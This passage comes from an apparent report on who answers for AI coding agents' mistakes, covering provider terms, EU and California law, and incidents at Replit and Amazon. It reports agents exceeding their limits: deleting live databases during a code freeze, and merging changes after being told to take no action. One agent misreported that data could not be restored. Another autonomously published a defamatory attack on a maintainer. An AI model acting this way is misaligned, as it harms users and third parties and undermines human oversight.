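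The two papers draw on the same respondents, so they don't independently confirm each other. Every respondent answered the question about people before the matching question about AI, which may have encouraged them to draw a contrast. An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues cite, found less difference in how reviewers behave. It gave 385 developers proposed code revisions to review, labeled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect on whether they accepted a revision, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The survey also asked which kind of missed defect felt more like the reviewer's failure, which bears directly on whether people feel answerable for an agent's mistakes, but *Plausible Is Not Enough* doesn't give the answers.

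Most developers in the survey by Dorner and colleagues expected to keep reviewing code. Over the next five years, 47% expected to spend more time on it and 23% expected to spend less. Several expected people to remain responsible for AI-written code, partly for legal reasons, and one expected to have to review both the code and the AI's review of it. They answered between December 2024 and November 2025, when agents produced much less code than they do now. In the later survey, 78% of respondents said the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

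That increase makes it harder for reviewers to act on the caution they describe. If the three reviewers in the illustrative team blocked every change they didn't have time to verify, they would hold up 146 changes a day. A manager who tells them to keep changes moving is asking them to approve code they don't understand, and can't fairly put all the blame on the reviewer whose name is on the approval.

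## Where do contracts and the law place responsibility?

The customers who paid twice can get their money back from the shop without anyone deciding whether the engineer deserves blame. The shop may then want to recover its losses from the company that provides the agent. The shop's chances depend first on the terms it accepted when it signed up.

### What customers agree to

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Providers generally give customers the rights to the tool's output and leave them responsible for checking that it is correct and lawful. Under OpenAI's terms, for example, users own the output and must evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate.

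Providers also limit what they might have to pay. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or an amount based on what the customer has paid, whichever is greater. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require customers to indemnify them, which means covering the provider's losses from certain claims. OpenAI indemnifies some business customers, but they lose this protection if they ignored or switched off the relevant safety features.

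*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found that every set of generative AI service terms it examined made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the provider's rules. None explained how users could control the outputs their inputs produced.

Treude thinks this arrangement made sense when coding tools were sophisticated autocomplete and programmers did most of the work. The terms treat handing a whole task to an agent as ordinary use of a product, however much the agent does on its own. He proposes attaching responsibility to specific events, such as starting a task, approving a plan or merging a change.

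### Nine events in two sets of documents

Farrag and Saber took up that proposal by comparing providers' terms with the technical documentation for the same products. In August 2026 they collected 121 documents, 14 of them duplicates. The collection covers four coding agents (Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), GitHub's own controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They divided the work into nine events: task assignment, plan approval, writing the change, opening the pull request, running the checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. For each event they recorded whichever of five dimensions applied:

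- **Authority:** who may act.
- **Execution:** who acted, and under which recorded identity.
- **Verification:** who must check the work, and whether anything forces them to.
- **Consequence:** whether the terms make the provider or the user responsible for the output.
- **Record:** what evidence of the event remains, and for how long.

The first attempt to sort the checks used a single scale, from enforced to merely advised. It failed on a Cursor product that enforces a check but has an agent carry it out. Each check was therefore classified by two separate questions: does work stop until the check happens, and does a person perform it?

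| | A person performs the check | Software performs the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Work stops until the check happens** | Required approvals on GitHub; Devin's request for permission before a hosted deployment | Cursor's approval agent; required automated tests |
| **Work can go on without it** | Advice to review a change before merging | Cursor's Bugbot and Devin Review, which comment on changes or report a status |

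A person may complete a compulsory check without reviewing the code carefully. By default, GitHub won't run its automated workflows on Copilot's pull requests until someone with write access clicks a button. GitHub advises reading the code first, but the workflows will run even if the person hasn't read it. Of the 15 compulsory checks that Farrag and Saber listed, customers can turn 13 on or off, or may have permission to bypass them.

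None of the 18 policy documents mentions any of the nine events in its software sense. Where the word "assignment" appears, it refers to the transfer of a contract or licence. The terms cover output in general, so Farrag and Saber could record the consequence only once for each provider.

They also found no document that describes a record showing that the user did the checking the terms require. GitHub's audit log shows that someone submitted a review but not whether it was an approval, and entries are kept for 180 days. The pull request shows approvals, but not whether anyone read the change.

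The "user" in these terms is usually a company. If the shop and its provider dispute who pays for a faulty change, the contract may settle that, but the manager won't learn from it which employee should have caught the fault.

### When the product does the customer's checking

Under clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms, users are responsible for evaluating the use of any suggestion and bear all the risks of using it. Cursor also offers PR Routing & Approval, a product whose agent can do this evaluation. The customer sets the approval criteria and the highest risk level at which the agent may approve a change. The agent estimates the risk of each pull request, considers AI reviewers' findings, and either approves the change or routes it to reviewers.

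The product has some safeguards. The agent withholds approval if an AI reviewer reports something that needs a person's attention, and a pull request can't loosen the approval rules and then pass under the looser version. But Farrag and Saber read all 32 Cursor pages in their collection and found no general requirement that a person approve an agent's change before it is merged.

Farrag and Saber don't think this contradicts the terms. On an ordinary reading of the contract, a customer remains responsible for an evaluation even after handing it to another person or to the provider's own software. They are concerned about the evidence, because the approval looks the same whether a person or the agent judged the change. If the shop used this product and the agent approved a faulty payment fix, the shop would still be responsible under clause 1.4, but an outsider couldn't tell from the approval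 whether anyone at the shop had evaluated the fix.

Another clause covers a feature that runs suggested code without manual confirmation. Customers who enable it are solely responsible for its effects and must have safeguards, testing and monitoring in place. No clause deals with an agent that approves pull requests.

Software has approved and merged changes for years, usually by fixed rules. A bot might accept any minor update to an outside component once the tests pass, without assessing what the update contains. Cursor's agent, by contrast, assesses the change itself. On 1 September 2026, two weeks after Farrag and Saber collected their documents, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's reviewer approve changes too.

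### An agent in the manual, output in the contract

GitHub's technical documentation describes Copilot as an agent that writes commits and opens pull requests but can't approve or merge them. Its terms of service make individual users responsible for reviewing, testing and validating the "output". The section on AI doesn't use the words "agent" or "autonomous". The closest the terms come to covering agents is an older rule that makes the owner of a machine account responsible for its actions.

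The terms for business customers, which GitHub replaced in March 2026, mention only agents that customers build or install from other companies' templates. Farrag and Saber searched three of GitHub's business documents for 21 expressions connected with checking output, such as "review" and "validate", and found no express duty to check it. Large companies, which probably run the most agents, therefore have a less explicit duty to check output under these documents than a single programmer does.

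One possible reason is that consumer contracts spell out duties that business contracts leave to general law. Anthropic's terms don't fit this explanation well, because the consumer and business versions each contain six of the 21 expressions. Sourcegraph, another coding company, also writes its AI terms for businesses, and they state the duty to review output in a document of only 647 words. GitHub's equivalent document is 951 words long and contains none of the expressions. But Farrag and Saber didn't retrieve the Microsoft product terms that GitHub's business terms refer to, and a company can have a legal duty that its contract never mentions.

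### How reliable are the gaps they found?

Several of these findings are claims that something is missing, and such claims are easy to get wrong. Farrag and Saber had other readers test their eight original claims of this kind, and those readers refuted five. For example, the first analysis found no check on merging in Claude Code's documentation, but a later reader found a page on its "auto mode", in which a second model blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. A person can then retry the merge by approving it manually.

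Three of the eight claims held up, one with a qualification. The finding that no document describes a record of the user's checking is the same type of claim, so it deserves some caution, although further readings didn't overturn it. An independent coder agreed with 23 of 25 decisions about whether checks were compulsory and who performed them, but many of the study's other judgements had no second reader. The case against Cursor also depends heavily on one web page.

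The study compares documents, and teams may be more or less careful than their documentation suggests. It includes no lawsuit decided by a missing record and no investigation that failed because of one, and it leaves out OpenAI's Codex. Its evidence shows that a contract can place the duty on a party other than the approver, but not how often this causes harm.

### California rules out one excuse

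A contract between the shop and its provider doesn't normally bind anyone else who is harmed. That person may be able to sue under the general law, and the company might reply that the agent acted by itself.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule therefore covers both the agent's developer and the shop that connected it to the payment system. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, added the section. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on 1 January 2026.

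The law doesn't make either of them automatically liable. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, the general rule already made people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A claimant relying on that rule still has to show that the shop was careless, perhaps by giving an agent administrator rights with nobody awake to supervise it. The shop can still present evidence about what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

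Part of Matthias's argument about machines that nobody can predict can still apply here. The shop can't use the agent's autonomy alone as a defence, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected this particular failure. That argument will become harder to make as developers publish more accounts of agents exceeding their instructions.

### The EU's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a named person. Farrag and Saber explain that Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and must support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. These organisations must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents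 certain risks, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

Article 26 requires something close to the combination of authority and capacity that is missing in Romanchuk and Bondar's responsibility vacuum. But the duty is to oversee a system, so a company could meet it without anyone understanding every decision. The article also doesn't set a minimum time for checking each decision.

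Neither duty applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of their role in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

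Most coding agents will probably remain outside these duties even then. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the Act that classifies coding agents as high-risk, and an online shop's payment code is unlikely to be classified that way. For critical infrastructure, the law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that the draft guidance covers only "safety components", which directly protect physical infrastructure. An AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre can qualify under this heading, but not one that manages trouble tickets, optimises a network or monitors its cybersecurity.

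The exception is a general-purpose agent that a provider advertises for almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising encouraged them. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the draft extends to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

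A customer can also take on the provider's duties by putting a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use. An operator might do so by letting a coding agent run a data centre's fire alarms, but would not by using it to tidy the company website's code. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

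### Paying without anyone being to blame

Under two older legal ideas, a victim can get compensation from a company without anyone first identifying a person there who was to blame. One of them is vicarious liability, where one party pays for another's wrong. An employer commonly has to compensate people whom an employee negligently harms while working, even if the employer chose and supervised that employee carefully. This gives the victim a defendant with money or insurance and gives the employer a reason to organise the work safely.

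Vicarious liability usually still requires an employee to have done something wrong. On the first night at the shop, a claimant could say that the engineer was careless to merge her fix alone. On the second night she was asleep, and the agent isn't a legal person who can commit a wrong, so the claimant would have to look for earlier carelessness, perhaps in the decision to give the agent her access rights. A court or legislature could close this gap by treating an agent's acts as those of its operator.

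Strict liability goes further, because the claimant doesn't have to prove anyone was careless. The main example for software is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected that date in May from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

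Suppose a company sells a heating controller, and in 2027 its coding agent merges a fault into the software before the controller goes on sale. The heating shuts down in January and a family's pipes burst. Software counts as a product under the directive, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The family has to prove that the controller was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to find out who approved the change or whether anyone did.

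Several rules would help the family:

- If they present a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the case is too technically complex to prove fully, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the family has shown to be likely. The company may try to rebut these presumptions.
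- The company's liability doesn't shrink because somebody else also contributed to the damage.
- The company can't use a contract to exclude or limit what it owes the family.

The last rule limits the terms that Treude examined. A company that is liable under the directive can't use a $100 cap against the injured person, though the cap may still govern a dispute between a provider and its customer.

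The directive also weakens the defence that Matthias gave the manufacturer of his adaptive lift. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by saying that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software within the manufacturer's control. It can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

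In the heating example, the controller's manufacturer is the obvious defendant. The agent's developer is harder to hold liable. The directive also covers makers of defective components, but an agent that wrote some of the code may not count as a component if it isn't part of the finished controller. The family might instead argue that the agent itself was a defective product, but they would then have to link its defect to the burst pipes.

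Many software failures fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim for their own damage, so if an agent deletes a company's customer database, the company has to rely on its contract or on other law. The customers who paid twice probably can't use the directive either, because they lost money without suffering any of the kinds of damage it covers.

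### What compensation leaves undone

Strict liability helps victims by letting them claim compensation without an explanation of why the change was made, but this means the explanation may never emerge. The heating company could pay for the burst pipes without finding out the reason itself or telling the family. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, but only evidence it still has. The family has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The agent's transcripts may be deleted long before then unless someone arranged to keep them.

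Payment doesn't correct the fault either. The company could compensate the family without changing the agent's access or relieving its overworked reviewers, especially if occasional claims cost less than hiring more people. The directive gives companies some reason to make repairs, because a manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its failure to supply necessary safety updates. A company that expects more claims may also limit what its agents can do, and its insurer may require it to.

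These pressures act on the company, often months before or after a particular merge. They restrain an agent working overnight only if someone has already responded to them by withholding a permission or adding a check the agent can't bypass. Telling the agent about the company's liability is a poor substitute, and could backfire as the small fine did in Okamoto's experiment. The engineer might also feel little pressure from a court judgment that her employer will pay, unless the company has decided in advance what she must answer for and given her enough time and authority to refuse a change.

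## How do organisations assign responsibility for agents, and does it hold after a failure?

In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Five months later, an agent at Amazon was reportedly making changes to part of the company's cloud when a service went down. Replit publicly blamed its own product, while Amazon publicly blamed an engineer's access rights.

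### Replit's agent deletes a database

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent and posting about it online. He had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. SaaStr, which he runs, later counted eleven all-caps warnings to the agent. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted live business data. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) puts the loss at 1,206 records of company executives. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version of the database. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data himself.

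Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent described panic and a "catastrophic failure of judgment", according to SFist (2025). The messages read like an engineer's confession but contained little he could use, and their one practical claim, about restoring the data, was wrong.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more useful explanation, writing that the agent had deleted data from the live application's production database while doing development work, and that this should never have been possible. NDTV reported that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised a post-mortem. SaaStr considered the agent's direct access to live data the biggest problem. It accepted some of the blame because it had never realised that development and the live application shared a single database.

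Replit then separated its test and live databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the first version, which gave developers a separate database for testing by default. Masad also announced better ways to restore data and a mode for planning with the agent without putting code at risk.

The Stack doubted that a quickly built test project should be called "production", and pointed out that Lemkin hadn't published his exact prompts. Without them, it is hard to judge how clear his instructions were. That matters less for the remedy, because a separate database protects live data whether the agent disregards eleven warnings or the user's warnings are confusing.

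### Amazon blames access rights

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and that its own engineers use. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, which cited four people familiar with the matter, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let Kiro make changes to a live system in mid-December 2025. The agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work without intervening, and that outages like this were "entirely foreseeable".

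Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual work. It said that only one service had failed, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role (a set of access rights) with broader permissions than expected. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

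These two accounts are compatible, since an engineer can have too much access and an agent can then use it badly. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports employees saying that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people running them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which would normally be required. By default Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer who started it can give that authorisation, so this check doesn't require a second person either.

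Amazon said it had since made peer review mandatory for production access. In its statement, it didn't name the engineer, mention consequences for anyone, or say who had configured the role. Whoever configured it may have had as much to explain as the person who used it. Masad, by contrast, answered under his own name to a customer who could argue with him in public and take his business elsewhere.

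The argument resumed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site failed several times in one week. *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* (Canadian Occupational Safety) cites reported losses of 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

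Amazon denied introducing any such requirement. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal Amazon document seen by journalists originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting that was to discuss it. A senior vice president also wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon may therefore have tightened review without adopting a rule specifically about AI.

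### Naming an owner in advance

A company can decide who will answer for an agent before anything goes wrong, rather than explaining itself after the damage, as Replit and Amazon did. Singapore's government published guidance on this in January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry (MDDI) presents it as the first comprehensive guide for companies. The current text, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), starts from the principle that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

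The framework illustrates how a company might divide the work:

- Leaders decide what agents may be used for, which data they may reach, and how staff should escalate problems.
- Product teams design, test and monitor the agents.
- Security teams set baseline protections and try to break them.
- Users follow the company's policies and report faults.

Where outside suppliers are involved, IMDA advises settling each party's obligations in the contract, and reconsidering the deployment if gaps remain.

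This division covers the necessary tasks, but four groups could each believe that another was watching the payment system. IMDA also recommends tying every agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and only the first of these is a person. If the online shop's manager traced the second double charge to "Payments", she would know which department to ask but might find nobody there who felt obliged to answer.

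One of the framework's case studies, on the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore, is more specific. The firm uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the system serves a legitimate need, remains accountable for its responsible use and ensures that people oversee it. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the agents, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. The owner doesn't have to understand every paragraph but must make sure that somebody checks it. The case study doesn't include a failure, so it can't show whether the owner would be held accountable for one.

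In Bovens's terms, a named owner restores the actor and the obligation to explain. The role takes some of a capable person's time, and the organisation has to get that person to accept the risk to their career. The arrangement becomes a formality when the owner has no power over the agent, or when the register still names someone who has changed jobs. A company could test for this by asking whether the owner can cut off the agent's access the same day without anyone else's permission.

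Companies that develop advanced AI don't always disclose who is responsible for controlling the agents they use internally. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents about these controls and found four duties without a publicly named owner: maintaining access policy, assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them quarterly, pausing or restricting agents, and reporting incidents. The developers may have assigned owners to all four internally, but outsiders can't tell whom to question if one goes undone.

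### What happened when British banks had to name people

Britain has tried naming the people responsible in advance across its financial industry. In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime followed, for banks in 2016 and for most other financial firms in 2019. A firm must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, and a regulator must approve the appointment. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager only if it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

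In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Abarca hadn't written the platform's software, but the authority found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised its outsourcing properly.

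An agent's owner could answer for the access and supervision she gave it, even if she can't explain the code it wrote.

It is harder to tell whether the regime makes managers more careful. When the Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed it in 2020, most firms said it had improved behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator. Fines on individuals have been rare, and Abarca's came five years after the failure. An engineering team might replace its agents several times in that period. The paperwork is also heavy enough that in 2025 the government proposed halving the regime's burden. A manager who fears a fine can put her effort into documenting that she took reasonable steps rather than into improving those steps.

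An ordinary software company has no regulator to approve its appointments or fine its managers. It can copy the written statement of responsibilities, but it has to question its managers and impose consequences itself.

### Asking a senior engineer to sign

The rule that Amazon denied adopting would have let a second person question a change before it took effect. A senior engineer can usually refuse a junior colleague's change more easily than a junior engineer can refuse a senior's, and she may remember why the payment system works as it does. By signing off on the change, she also becomes answerable for the result.

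Senior engineers' time is scarce. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Roytburg, although the figures don't show how many of those people reviewed code. Senior engineers can understand only so many changes in a day, so if many AI-assisted changes await their approval, they could end up signing off without properly reviewing them. Junior engineers might also check their own work less, expecting someone more experienced to find the mistakes.

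A rule about AI-assisted changes is also weak because it relies on engineers to say when they used AI, and an engineer who wants to avoid the queue can leave that out. The rule might not have covered the one March incident that involved AI, in which, by Amazon's account, a person acted on bad advice. The reported 90-day reset doesn't rely on disclosure, because it applies to changes to about 335 critical systems whether a person or AI wrote them. Canadian Occupational Safety reports that engineers working on these systems must get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks.

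### Grading the review by risk

Reviewing every change at the same depth wastes attention on harmless ones. IMDA recommends that companies require human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, and unusual behaviour such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its task. For the riskiest actions, a company can require approvers to record their reasons, which restores some of the duty to explain.

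Tencent, the Chinese technology company, does this in CodeBuddy, its coding agent. The framework gives these default settings:

| What the agent wants to do | Does a person have to approve it? |
|---|---|
| Read files | No |
| Edit files | Yes, for that session only |
| Run a command on the computer | Yes, after which the approval is permanent for that project or command |
| Send a network request | Yes |
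| Use an outside tool | Depends on rules to allow, ask or refuse, with a trust check when a new tool server is first connected |

CodeBuddy also asks for approval again when a command looks suspicious, even if it resembles one the user has already approved. For complex commands, it adds a plain-language explanation, such as that a backup will only read the database, which helps users who can't read the command. But the explanation comes from the product making the request, so the user may approve a dangerous command because the explanation is wrong, or approve an accurately described command that is the wrong one to run.

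Graded review takes less work than reading everything, but somebody has to set the grades and revise them as the software changes. It becomes a formality when users approve whole categories in advance to avoid being asked. Tencent lets users and organisations loosen the defaults for low-risk projects. This is sensible as long as someone remembers to change the setting if one of those projects is later connected to live customer data.

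IMDA suggests watching for two signs that people have stopped reviewing properly: they rarely reject or modify what the agent proposes, and they respond very quickly. Both signs are ambiguous. If an approver rejects one request in 200, she may be inattentive, or the agent may be good. Her manager could find out more by mixing a few plainly faulty requests in with the real ones.

Huang argues that this sort of oversight works at the wrong level, because the user authorises a task and the system checks individual operations, but the harm appears in the overall outcome. Someone might approve 47 reasonable steps without approving their combined effect. This is a fair objection to approving an agent's work one command at a time, but it is less convincing for the Amazon and Replit incidents. Each reportedly included a single step, deleting an environment or a database, that any sensible grading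 would have rated as highest risk. The problem was that the agent could take that step without a second person's agreement.

Sometimes removing a permission works better than granting it in degrees. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands on live systems at all. Replit's separate database follows the same reasoning, and it doesn't depend on the user staying alert.

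### One owner for a whole system

Huang's objection does support giving someone responsibility for the result as a whole. Romanchuk and Bondar similarly suggested making a person responsible for batches of changes. The owner of the shop's payment system would answer for everything that agents merge into it, including changes she never read. She couldn't excuse a failure by saying that each change had passed its own review. The agent teams in the sepsis experiment also did better with a safety lead who covered the whole program.

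Suppose agents merge 146 changes that nobody has had time to study, and the owner reads 20 of them, chosen at random. If seven of the 146 are faulty, her sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one faulty change. If only one is faulty, the chance is 14%. She also has to recognise the fault when she reads it. Sampling can therefore show her that her agents have started making frequent mistakes, but it's a poor defence against a rare mistake that deletes the customer records, so she also needs limits on what any agent can do.

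When individual approvals mean little, assigning each system an owner makes someone answerable for it again. This helps less with explaining decisions, because the owner may be unable to say why a particular change looked acceptable. It can also be unfair to her if she has to accept more changes each month and has no power to slow the agents down. Her ownership is a formality if she has so many systems that she couldn't describe what last week's changes did to any of them.

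### Approving an emergency change afterwards

Each of these arrangements needs an exception for emergencies, such as Google's emergency override, in case the payment system fails at night when nobody is awake to approve a fix. In a review afterwards, someone can still explain the change and answer questions about it, but the review can't prevent the harm. Putting off the review makes the override easy to use, so it is tempting outside emergencies too.

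Late reviewers have less reason to object, because the change is already live and the crisis has passed. The review may also never happen, as with four of the merges that broke Bashi AI's review rule.

An agent that responds to alarms can treat every night as an emergency. IMDA recommends refusing an agent's action by default when the people who should approve it can't be reached. At the online shop, this could leave customers unable to pay until morning. As a compromise, the shop could let the agent take only steps that are easy to undo, such as restoring yesterday's version of the code. The agent would then have to wait for a person before adding four new lines to the payment system. That would have prevented the second double charge, but if yesterday's version had the same fault, the shop would still have to phone the engineer.

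### Causes before culprits

After a failure, many software teams write a post-mortem, an account of what happened and what should change. In a "blameless" post-mortem, colleagues assume that the person who made the mistake had understandable reasons, and they look for what allowed the mistake to do damage. The idea is that people will be more truthful if they don't expect punishment. The team gets a fuller explanation but gives up most of the threat of a sanction, which Bovens considers part of accountability. The engineer is still under some pressure, because she has to explain her decision to people whose opinion matters to her.

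After a failure, leniency can encourage the engineer who widened the agent's access and the colleague who approved its work without reading it to say what they know. They may be the only people who know that everyone on the team did the same. Leniency towards the agent achieves nothing, because its saved transcript is equally complete whether or not anyone plans to retrain it.

Amazon has reviewed its own failures for more than two decades through a process it calls Correction of Error. In its public statement about Kiro, it blamed only "user error", which doesn't explain why an engineer had more access than anyone expected. Blaming "AI error" wouldn't have explained it either. In its March statement, Amazon went a little further and conceded that its systems had let one team's mistake spread more widely than it should have, a problem an engineer can fix without deciding whom to punish.

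Honest post-mortems take hours of skilled people's time, and the repairs they recommend take longer. A post-mortem becomes a formality when the repairs never happen, or when people settle on a convenient cause before they meet. If the Financial Times is right that a reference to AI was deleted from the document about Amazon's outages, the engineers who met to discuss them started with fewer possible causes than the first draft listed. Outsiders can rarely compare versions, because Amazon publishes a full post-mortem only about once a year, by The Stack's count.

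Amazon sensibly announced mandatory peer review after the Kiro outage, but The Stack noted that the company hadn't specified who counted as a "peer" or whether the rule covered an agent's access. If a second agent can be the peer, Kiro could delete another environment with every required approval but no second person involved.

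## Can an identity for the agent tie its acts to a person?

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The agent had its own name, GitHub account and blog, but nobody could find out who was running it. By contrast, people at least knew which company to ask after the failures at Replit and Amazon.

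### An agent with an account and no known operator

The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib. The project had labelled the task a "Good first issue", according to Willison (2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he closed the pull request because matplotlib requires any new code to have a person behind it who can show that they understand it. The agent researched him online and published a 1,100-word post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised and kept submitting code to other projects.

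MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no AI company could simply switch it off. Shambaugh could reconstruct much of what it had done from its GitHub activity. It worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This pattern suggested that the agent was working by itself, but did not indicate whose agent it was.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and described the agent as a social experiment. The operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything it did. When the agent told the operator about comments on its work, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. Shambaugh thinks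 there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent.

He can only estimate probabilities because he has no log of the exchanges between the operator and the agent. The operator published the file that set the agent's personality, which included the line "Don't stand down", but nobody could check that the file was genuine. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator also deleted the agent's virtual machine. In Bovens's terms, the operator gave an account of their conduct but avoided most of the questioning and all of the formal consequences.

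At Bashi AI, agents had worked under a person's name. The agent MJ Rathbun had its own name, which solved that problem but left no link to a person. An investigator needs the agent's name, the person's name and some evidence connecting them.

### From a login to a delegation record

An agent first needs an identity of its own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes between the model, the configured agent, the running process, and the authority a person has delegated to it. Two sessions with the same model and instructions share the first two, so the shop's manager can't tell from the name of the model or agent which session merged a faulty fix.

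*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one conversation with one user. One part of the ID would identify the system and another the instance. The ID could link to information such as a description of the system, its past incidents, and any instances that started this one or that it started. But according to a figure that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities at all, and 45.6% run them on shared keys.

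The agent also needs a credential that limits what it can do. Many websites already use a standard called OAuth for this. If a traveller wants her calendar app to read her flight bookings, the airline's website can give the app a token, a piece of data that lets it read the bookings without knowing her password. The token can expire, and she can cancel it. The shop could give its agent a token that only lets it open pull requests on the payment code and that expires at six in the morning. A token like that would have stopped the Bashi AI session from merging two pull requests after Manji had told it to take no action.

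South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, separate limits on resources, such as read-only access to a folder, from limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report". Ordinary software can reliably enforce resource limits, but it usually can't tell whether a step belongs to a task. A language model can try to judge this, but it may misread an instruction or follow a malicious one. The paper suggests letting a model translate a user's plain-English limits into formal permissions, which the user then checks. The user may miss an error in the translation, especially if the permissions run to several pages.

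South and colleagues also describe how to connect the agent to the person who authorised it:

1. The engineer logs in through an identity provider, such as her company's login service, which issues a signed token that identifies her.
2. She registers the agent, which gets a token with its own identifier and, if she wishes, a description of its abilities and limitations.
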